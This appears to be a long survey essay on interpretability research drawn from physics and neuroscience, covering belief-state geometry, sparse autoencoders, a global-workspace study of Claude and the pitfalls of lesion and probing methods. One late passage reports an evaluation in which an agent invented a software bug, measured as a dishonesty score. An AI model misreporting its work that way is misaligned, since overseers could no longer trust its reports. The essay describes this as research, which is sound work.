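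The theory didn't guarantee any of this. A 2001 theorem by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network can predict the next token as well as possible only if it retains everything about the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is much less obvious, so they treated it as a hypothesis. The theory also doesn't require the beliefs to be readable by a weighted sum. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the three-digit process perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly. When asked why trained networks do store beliefs linearly, Shai said he didn't have a good explanation.

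### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works through a text one token at a time, with each belief depending on the one before. Attention looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what they contribute. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how a one-layer transformer gets round this. They proposed that attention computes the best approximation it can by treating each token as separate evidence:

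$$\text{belief} \approx P(\text{state}) + \sum_{\text{tokens}} \big[P(\text{state} \mid \text{token}) - P(\text{state})\big]$$

For example, take a version of Mess3 that stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and emits that state's own letter with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the sum gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact update gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The sum therefore produces a slightly different fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found this fractal in the residual stream straight after attention. The feed-forward block then transformed it into the correct one.

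The formula also gives the rate at which old tokens should lose influence. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, each step multiplies a token's influence by 1 − 3*x*, which is 0.55 in the example. The attention weights in the trained network fell at about this rate. The researchers had noticed the match before they derived the full theory, so the theory explains it more than predicts it.

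Their result for larger values of *x* is more convincing. When *x* is above 1/3, the factor is negative. A machine with *x* = 0.45 stays in the same state only a tenth of the time, so an A is evidence for the first state now, against it one step later and for it again the step after that. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) can't represent this pattern, but two heads can if one adds and the other subtracts. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a network with one head learned only part of the geometry and predicted worse, and that adding a second head fixed both problems. Someone who examined only the trained weights might have found the two opposing heads but would have had trouble explaining why the network needed them.

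The account fits best when the machine emits its own letter between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. The fit worsens outside that range, including at the 85 per cent used in the 2024 experiment. The researchers also couldn't fully describe what the feed-forward block does. Mateusz Piotrowski discovered the algorithm and ran most of the experiments, with Shai as his mentor, while Riechers developed the mathematics with both of them. The researchers had to do ordinary interpretability work on attention heads before the theory from physics could explain how a transformer computes anything.

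### Keeping track of several things at once

Large models are a harder problem because text on the internet reflects so many hidden circumstances that representing beliefs about every combination of them would take far more dimensions than any residual stream has. Shai and Riechers wrote in 2024 that real networks must be compressing their beliefs, but acknowledged that they didn't know how.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, suggested an answer. They ran five three-state processes side by side and combined the five outputs into a single token, so the network received only one of 432 possible tokens at each step. A belief about every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, a network can store a separate belief about each one without losing information, and this takes only two dimensions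 per process, or 10 in total.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream. Storing the combinations would have required 135 dimensions to reach the same level. The main network had only 120, so it needed a more compact representation, but the researchers report similar results for networks with 480 dimensions, which had enough room to store the combinations. The parts of the stream devoted to different processes were nearly at right angles to one another.

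They then corrupted the data by replacing some tokens at random. The observer can no longer tell whether a given token carries information about the five processes, so its beliefs about them become linked, and storing those beliefs separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. In networks trained on heavily corrupted data, they expanded again later, as the networks began to learn the links. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts. A more mundane explanation is that networks first learn whatever reduces the loss fastest, which is probably tracking each process separately.

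Riechers had also brought a more exotic idea from physics, that quantum states can sometimes summarise the past of an ordinary random process in less memory than a classical description needs. He told AXRP that he thought neural networks did something similar. The group made that case in a 2025 paper, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, and two of the five processes in the 2026 experiment are of the kind that paper studied. The claim is about the mathematics the networks use, not the physics of the computer chips.

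### Tests by other researchers, and natural language

In its first funding request, Simplex listed stress-testing the approach as the first of three goals. One weakness was that the 2024 paper had found the beliefs without showing that the network used them. To find out, researchers had to change the beliefs and see what happened, as with the "Texas" feature.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this with two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained on the exchange stored a separate belief about each agent, and a linear fit recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The team then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, and the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the values the theory implies. This is good evidence that the network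 relies on the beliefs, although the team reports that it couldn't steer every process this way. Two of the four authors, Fernando Rosas and Alexander Boyd, also co-wrote Simplex's 2026 paper, so the test is only partly independent.

All of these networks learned from artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model. The researchers prompted it with long sequences from hidden Markov models, without further training, and linear regression recovered the beliefs from its activations. The fit was better than for random or shuffled beliefs. The activations also contained more information about the beliefs than the correct next-token probabilities did, except for Mess3, where this was expected because those probabilities already determine the belief.

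A model trained on human text can track beliefs about an artificial process when it encounters one, but this doesn't show that it does the same when it reads a novel. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes this objection to the 2024 paper, in which the hidden Markov model determined the whole toy language. As a more realistic test, it proposes hiding a variable with a known set of values in otherwise natural-looking text, so researchers still have a correct answer to compare against.

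The most direct approach is to search a language model's activations for triangles and their relatives without knowing in advance what they represent. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attempts this, and treats it as an open question whether beliefs about things like a word's grammatical role form these shapes. It also describes how several features that each cover a different part of a range of contexts, such as the beginning, middle and end of a document, can together span a triangle even if the model never holds a mixed belief about anything. Researchers would therefore also have to show that the points inside the shape predict something the corners don't.

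### What the physics added

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Riechers what the work added, given that people have had Bayes' theorem for a very long time. A computer scientist could have written down every equation in the 2024 paper. The update rule is ordinary Bayesian filtering, which AI researchers were using in the 1990s to plan actions with incomplete information. Shai and colleagues also cite machine learning research from 2019 that described trained predictors in a similar way.

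Computational mechanics added the habit of treating the whole set of beliefs as an object with a shape. Marzen and Crutchfield had published on Mess3 in 2017, and others in the field had studied why such sets are fractals, so people who knew this literature had a specific picture to look for in a transformer. The theory carried over in the sense that it predicted a measurement that others would hardly have thought to make. The second attention head is another good example, because it connects a property of the data to a requirement on the architecture.

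As with the toy models of superposition, the main reservation is that the researchers chose the data. They used processes for which the theory gives an exact answer, and English isn't known to resemble a simple hidden Markov model. The prediction could still have failed, since a network might have kept information about only the last few letters or stored its belief states in a form that was hard to read out.

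Shai and colleagues reply that any collection of token sequences can be described as the output of a hidden Markov model, provided the model may have infinitely many states. This is true but doesn't help much, because a description that fits every possible dataset rules nothing out. The theory's successful predictions all came from knowing which model produced the data, and nobody knows the model for English. The transfer has succeeded for small artificial datasets, but it remains unproven for the systems people use until someone derives a prediction about natural text that could turn out wrong.

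The contribution of Shai's neuroscience is harder to identify. His expectations about mechanism were wrong, by his own account, and the theory came from physics. He compares the toy processes to the tasks neuroscientists design for rats, in which researchers try to find the simplest task that still involves the ability they are studying, then look inside the brain. He may have drawn on his neuroscience experience here, though physicists build toy models for the same reason.

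### Singular learning theory at Timaeus

The mathematician Daniel Murfet has made a similar attempt with a different theory. He trained in algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe, and left a tenured professorship to work full-time at Timaeus, the AI safety non-profit he founded with Jesse Hoogland. Murfet says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* that he followed deep learning only from a distance until he came across the work of Sumio Watanabe, who had shown that a deep part of algebraic geometry is central to Bayesian statistics. Timaeus expected Watanabe's subject, singular learning theory, to lead to a better understanding of large learning machines.

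While computational mechanics describes what a trained network does as it processes input, singular learning theory deals with how training produced the weights. It treats the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height. Pictures of this landscape usually show a bowl, which Murfet considers very misleading, because the weights of a real network can change in many directions without affecting the loss at all.

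The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom of this kind a network has. Suppose a network has two weights, and we mark every setting near the trained one whose loss is higher by no more than some tolerance. If the loss is shaped like a round bowl around the trained setting, dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the marked area by 100, and the coefficient is 1. If it is shaped like a long straight trough, because one of the weights makes no difference, the area is divided by only 10, and the coefficient is 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more settings perform almost equally well. According to the theory, a network with a lower coefficient has learned a simpler function, which is likely to generalise better.

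Murfet and his colleagues tested these ideas on Anthropic's toy model of superposition, which is simple enough for them to calculate the loss exactly. They found that the places where the loss has this kind of freedom governed training as the theory predicts. The team has since used the coefficient to detect the stages of training when new circuits appear, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

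Riechers told AXRP that he was a little confused by the use of singular learning theory on neural networks, though he thought it would probably prove useful. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which takes into account all the settings of the weights that fit the data, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill. The toy-model result partly addresses this concern, since it concerned networks that had actually been trained. For a large model, nobody can calculate the true landscape, because that would require the average loss over all the text the model could ever be given. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient from samples, and Murfet says that whether this works is an empirical question.

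## Neuroscientists' theories applied to language models

Simplex's theory of prediction came from physics. Neuroscience contributed sparse coding, a method for finding features, and more recently a theory of consciousness that Anthropic tested on its own models. Sparse coding can be useful for language models even if brains turn out not to use it, but a theory of consciousness is harder to apply to a language model because it describes how the parts of a brain work together, and a transformer has different parts.

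### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex that each respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. By the mid-1990s, several groups had trained algorithms on photographs to try to produce units like these, but none had obtained a full set with all three properties. Olshausen and Field tried a new objective in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), looking for a code that describes natural images accurately while using only a few units at a time.

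They treated each patch of an image *I* as a weighted sum of patterns φ. The patterns are the same for every image, while their strengths *a* change from one image to the next. Leaving out a scaling constant, the cost to minimise is

$$E = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\Big(I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. One penalty they tried was the sum of the absolute values of the strengths. Two patterns with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same sum of squares as one pattern with a strength of 1, but their penalty is 1.4 instead of 1, so this penalty favours the single pattern.

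Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images built from parts they had chosen, and it recovered the parts. They then trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were small edges at various positions, angles and scales, although the objective didn't specify edges. The match with simple cells was imperfect, since the patterns were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for the cells.

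Later researchers doubted that the cortex could learn this way, because the learning rule seemed to require each synapse to have information about distant neurons. The model also didn't explain why some simple cells respond to movement in only one direction. These problems don't matter for interpretability researchers, who only need a way to find the parts of a signal.

The algorithm also works when there are more patterns than dimensions, as superposition requires. The 1996 experiment had fewer patterns than pixels, but in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) were particularly interested in codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

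### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder applies nearly the same objective to a language model's activations. Olshausen and Field found the strengths for each image by running a calculation until it settled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder, which estimates all the strengths in one step, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. A simple version of the general form in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) is

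$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the list of feature strengths, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each column of *W*ᵈ is the direction of one feature.

For example, take an activation with two numbers, *h* = (−1.1, 1.8), and an autoencoder with three features. Suppose the encoder multiplies the activation by each feature's direction and subtracts 0.1:

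| Feature | Direction | Product with *h* | After subtracting 0.1 | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1.10 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.78 | −0.88 | 0 |

Only the second feature is active. With no decoder bias, the decoder multiplies that feature's direction by its strength, 2, to get (−1.2, 1.6). The two numbers are off by 0.1 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.05. If the penalty is 0.2 times the total strength, it adds 0.4 and the loss is 0.45.

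The autoencoder could have rebuilt the activation exactly by giving the first feature a strength of 0.25 and the second 2.25. The loss would then have been 0.50, all of it from the penalty, so the one-feature answer is better. But if the penalty were 0.05 times the total strength, the one-feature answer would have a loss of 0.15 and the exact one 0.125. The number of features that seem to be present therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

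Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over a huge number of activations while the language model stays fixed. The learned features have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by adding its direction to the model's activations and seeing what changes.

### How the method reached language models

Sparse autoencoders draw on both sparse coding and signal processing. Olshausen and Field compared their patterns to wavelets, a standard tool in signal processing, and acknowledged that several learning algorithms used similar principles. Machine learning researchers then developed the autoencoder form. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, cites work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on images and found features such as edges. The 2011 version already had the absolute-value penalty.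 By the time anyone tried the method on a language model, a machine learning researcher could have learned it without reading any neuroscience.

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had tested sparse autoencoders on toy data in 2022, much as Olshausen and Field had used artificial images. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023), which Sharkey co-wrote, reported success on real language models. The method needed only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the models had. Its features scored higher than those from comparable methods when a language model tried to explain them, and they let the team locate the causes of a behaviour more precisely. The team hoped this would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model wouldn't deceive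 people. Later tests of sparse autoencoders were less encouraging.

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features in its main experiment. Bricken had trained in biology, where he could easily have learned about sparse coding, but his co-authors included the astrophysicist Jermyn and the mathematician Batson. Another group had published much the same idea a few weeks earlier. Neither paper lists its authors' degrees, so we can't tell from the papers whether anyone's training led them to the method. Researchers would probably have applied it to language models at about the same time without any one of these people.

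### Describing a model as a biologist would

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, borrowed biology's style of explanation more than its theories. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku one behaviour at a time, as a biologist might describe an unfamiliar animal organ by organ. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. They then tested the graph by suppressing or replacing features, for example in the model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

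In another example, the model added 36 and 59 using one pathway to estimate the sum and another to get the last digit. When someone asked how it had done this, its reply described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. Researchers couldn't have discovered this mismatch by asking the model, which is a good reason for studying its internal workings.

The graphs gave the team a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show the method at its best. The analysis also depended on machine learning techniques for finding features and estimating their effects. Biology contributed a willingness to describe particular mechanisms in detail without expecting a general law, but a patient researcher could learn this in many fields.

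### Global workspace theory

In 2026 the same group took a much more specific idea from neuroscience, global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s to explain why people are aware of only a little of what their brains do. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The person can then talk about it, remember it for a moment or use it to solve a new problem.

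Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons. They proposed that cells with long connections, especially in the front of the brain, sustain the selected information and spread it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this found in experiments on people. One is "ignition", a sudden jump in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, which happens fully or not at all. The other is a bottleneck, so that someone concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

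### Looking for a workspace in Claude

People can usually report what they are conscious of, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for information that a model was ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at that token and every later one. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

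$$J_\ell = \text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \qquad (t' \ge t)$$

Multiplying an activation by the matrix *J* estimates the activation's typical effect on the final residual stream. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a ranking of words. *J* is averaged over prompts because an activation can lead to a word on one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

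This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. The calculation is sparse coding again, except that the directions come from the vocabulary and are fixed in advance. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

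They tested its role mainly by swapping one word's direction for another's. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time.

The team also tested whether swapping any representation of a middle step, such as the spider, would change the answer, or only one in the J-space. They represented the middle steps without the lens and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, although it accounted for only about a tenth to a seventh of the representation's variance. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer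 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space.

The theory also requires many processes to be able to read the same content. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

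The team also tested what the model could do without the workspace. While the model read a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This resembles the difference between being able to report a fact and using it automatically.

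### Objections to the comparison

Dehaene and Naccache thought the first draft hadn't shown ignition. The team has since added an experiment that blends two country names into one ambiguous input. In the early layers, the J-space part of the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it settled sharply on one country or the other. The theory predicts this kind of result. But the activation as a whole also settled on one country, only somewhat less quickly, and other researchers had already found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers without assuming a workspace.

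The model's capacity is also hard to compare with that of human working memory, which can usually hold three or four items. About 25 word directions were active in the model at once, but many were related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Unlike a brain, a transformer has no loops to sustain a thought. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can do what a loop does, but only for a limited number of steps, and that the model can extend its reasoning by writing text and reading it back. Still, attention can look up anything earlier in the text, so the model has less need to keep a thought active. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories of a conversation, so its sense of self is probably very different from ours.

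Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness raised a more basic problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but say these might reach the rest of the network by many separate routes, without forming a single workspace. A traditional global workspace also connects specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that Claude has such modules.

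The lens itself could explain some of the apparent broadcasting. It selects directions because they affect the output in many contexts, so Butlin and colleagues would expect those directions to have large effects inside the model as well. It also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. If the model has a real workspace, the J-space is probably a rough approximation of it.

The division between automatic and deliberate tasks is weaker than the Spanish example suggests. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with a hidden middle step and badly damaged translation. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, though most people would have to think about those. Gurnee and colleagues suggest one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass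 the workspace could never be false. They also admit they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced so far, but they remain highly uncertain. Scientists developed workspace theory to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may leave out conditions for consciousness that every human brain meets and a computer doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

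### What the neuroscience contributed

Neel Nanda, who trained in mathematics, says in his commentary that he already suspected models had something like a working memory. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball before it is clear whether that fact will be needed. Many later computations might need it, so it makes sense to store it in a form they can all use. Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but he has no strong opinion on whether the working memory resembles a global workspace.

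Someone could therefore have predicted the central finding without neuroscience. Still, it was Lindsey's team that ran these tests, and Dehaene and Naccache argue that rival theories of consciousness offered fewer concrete suggestions about what to look for. Both researchers helped develop the theory, so they have a stake in its success. They disclose that Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft of their commentary.

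The workspace account led to at least one testable prediction. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its ethical principles when interrupted during a task, without training it on the task itself. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" raised it to 0.22. This is good evidence for the link between speech and reasoning, but that link is only part of the theory. Earlier machine learning research had also already found that training on explanations can change behaviour when the explanations are absent.

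Dehaene and Naccache's clearest contribution was to suggest experiments that psychologists use on people. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the country they suggested or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected how well the model named France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say France under either instruction. The early representation therefore seems to help the model hold back an obvious answer. An experiment that only asked for the country would not have shown this.

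They also proposed adapting a test in which an animal has to link two events separated by a pause. In Lindsey's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurts the model's performance only when there is a gap. But a gap might simply make the task harder, so the team would need to show that removing the J-space doesn't hurt performance on equally difficult tasks without a gap.

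## Lesions, stimulation and controls: neuroscience's methods and their known errors

Neuroscientists also have methods that don't depend on any theory of how the brain works. They record from cells, damage or stimulate tissue, and look for patterns across populations of neurons. Interpretability researchers do much the same to artificial networks. Neuroscientists have spent decades finding out how these methods can lead to wrong conclusions, and in a new field that knowledge might be more useful than the methods.

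### Laboratory methods and their counterparts

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the two sets of tools using David Marr's three levels of explanation. At the computational level, a cash register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might work with decimal digits and carry from one column to the next. At the implementation level, it might be a mechanical device or a silicon chip.

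He and his colleagues thought interpretability researchers had concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. For instance, researchers studying deception might look for the components that produce a model's lies before anyone had defined what counts as a lie for an AI system.

The main laboratory methods have fairly close counterparts in networks:

| Laboratory method | Counterpart in a network | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
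|---|---|---|---|
| Recording from single cells | Checking which inputs activate a neuron or feature | The unit's activity goes with some property of the input | Whether the network uses that activity |
| Lesion | Ablation | The behaviour depends on this part when the rest is intact | What the part computes |
| Stimulation | Steering (adding a direction to the activations) | Activity here can cause the behaviour | Whether it normally does |
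| Population analysis | Probing, or summarising activations in a few dimensions | Many units together carry some information | Whether the network uses the information |

David Bau told Persuasion that many questions about a network come down to what information it contains and what information it uses. Recording and probing provide evidence about what it contains, but a researcher has to intervene to find out what it uses.

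A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Those activations can contain information that nothing later in the network uses. Similarly, someone could get a good estimate of a car's speed from a microphone under its bonnet, but muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car.

Recordings can also fit several descriptions of the same cell. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also fires for pool tables and cats' faces but not for snail shells or dobermanns.

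Cammarata then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of them. Using current AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. Neel Nanda objects that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron could have another role in combination with others. The article also doesn't mention running the procedure on neurons with shuffled responses. That comparison would help, because an AI tool can probably find a theme in many unrelated examples.

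Lesions provide more evidence about cause, but they may reveal little about function. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells Yuri Lazebnik's joke about how a biologist would study a radio. The biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and perhaps find that they buzz, which would show that a radio needs the transistor to sound normal. An engineer would trace the circuit and be able to build another radio.

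Stimulation can mislead because researchers choose its strength, and strong enough stimulation can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. Combining methods leaves fewer possible explanations if a feature is active when the theory predicts, the behaviour fails without it, and a modest increase in the feature brings the behaviour back.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

These methods are hard to test on brains, because nobody knows the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore applied them to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*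 as three behaviours of one animal.

They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, and most computer science undergraduates learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors.

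In their lesion study of a simulated microprocessor, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases only one. The transistors that only one game needed help carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the other games happened not to need. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game. Three games are also too few to show that a transistor is specific to any of them, because a fourth might need it too.

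The recordings were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

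Averaging the activity within regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings. Neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms are a clue to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they were by-products of the computation.

They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

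Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six followed the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another followed the chip's switching between reading from memory and writing to it. Both findings were correct, but they explained little about how the chip runs a program.

The measurements were mostly accurate, and the mistakes came from treating them as explanations. But Jonas and Kording describe their study as a test of the "naïve use" of the methods. They simulated only the start of each game, whereas an experienced neuroscientist would try to design a task that isolates one function. They say lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

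Nanda and colleagues later studied a system much like that, a network that only added modulo 113. Removing parts of it was informative because they already had a specific algorithm in mind and could predict which parts mattered. This fits Jonas and Kording's view that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if one had a way of guessing it. Nanda and colleagues arrived at their guess by recognising a Fourier transform, and ablation was then a good way to test it.

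### A dead salmon and a random network

A simpler check is to run an analysis on something that can't have the mechanism researchers are looking for. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas in the salmon where activity seemed to correlate with the task.

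A scan involves thousands of measurements, and some will pass a statistical test by chance. With 1,000 independent tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 would pass even if there were no real effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.005 per cent. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the salmon study's only figure showed the results before correction, so many readers misunderstood its message. The 2025 paper also reports a scan of a new salmon, which reproduced the results both before and after correction.

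*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same lesson to neural networks. The team gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing, and then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive. This was the easy case to fix, because correcting for the number of tests should remove such weak correlations.

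The same team then compared BERT's trained version with 100 random versions. They trained probes on 1,000 sentences to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and always scored them on sentences left out of their training. At every layer, the trained network's probes did much better than guessing. But at no layer could the team distinguish them statistically from the random networks' probes. The test was

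$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If six of them matched the trained network, the p-value would be 7/101, or about 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Unlike the dead salmon, a network with random weights responds to its input. Each word gets its own list of random numbers, so a probe can learn that the list for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network computed the reviewer's opinion. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't catch this mistake, because the accuracy isn't due to chance.

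The right control therefore depends on the claim. In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. They did better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but a random network with the same design would contain about as much, so there is no evidence that training put it there.

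The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to revisit Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. That finding had suggested that the model had something like a map. This time the control kept the model's learned starting list of numbers for each token and randomised only the layers above. On a scale where 1 means locating every place perfectly, probes scored about 0.45 on the starting lists alone and still scored about 0.38 after the random layers.

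The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among the random networks. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its layers, but much of the apparent map was already in the starting lists. Even a small improvement can produce a gap that size if the random networks all score about the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar failures of other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to affect a network's output, can look just as plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Researchers have also found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in untrained transformers.

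### Locating a function in the wrong place

A random network is a poor control for lesion studies because it may have no behaviour to damage. The typical error in lesion studies is a localisation illusion, in which an intervention leads a researcher to assign a function to the wrong part of a network.

One cause is redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and two internal parts that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1:

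$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

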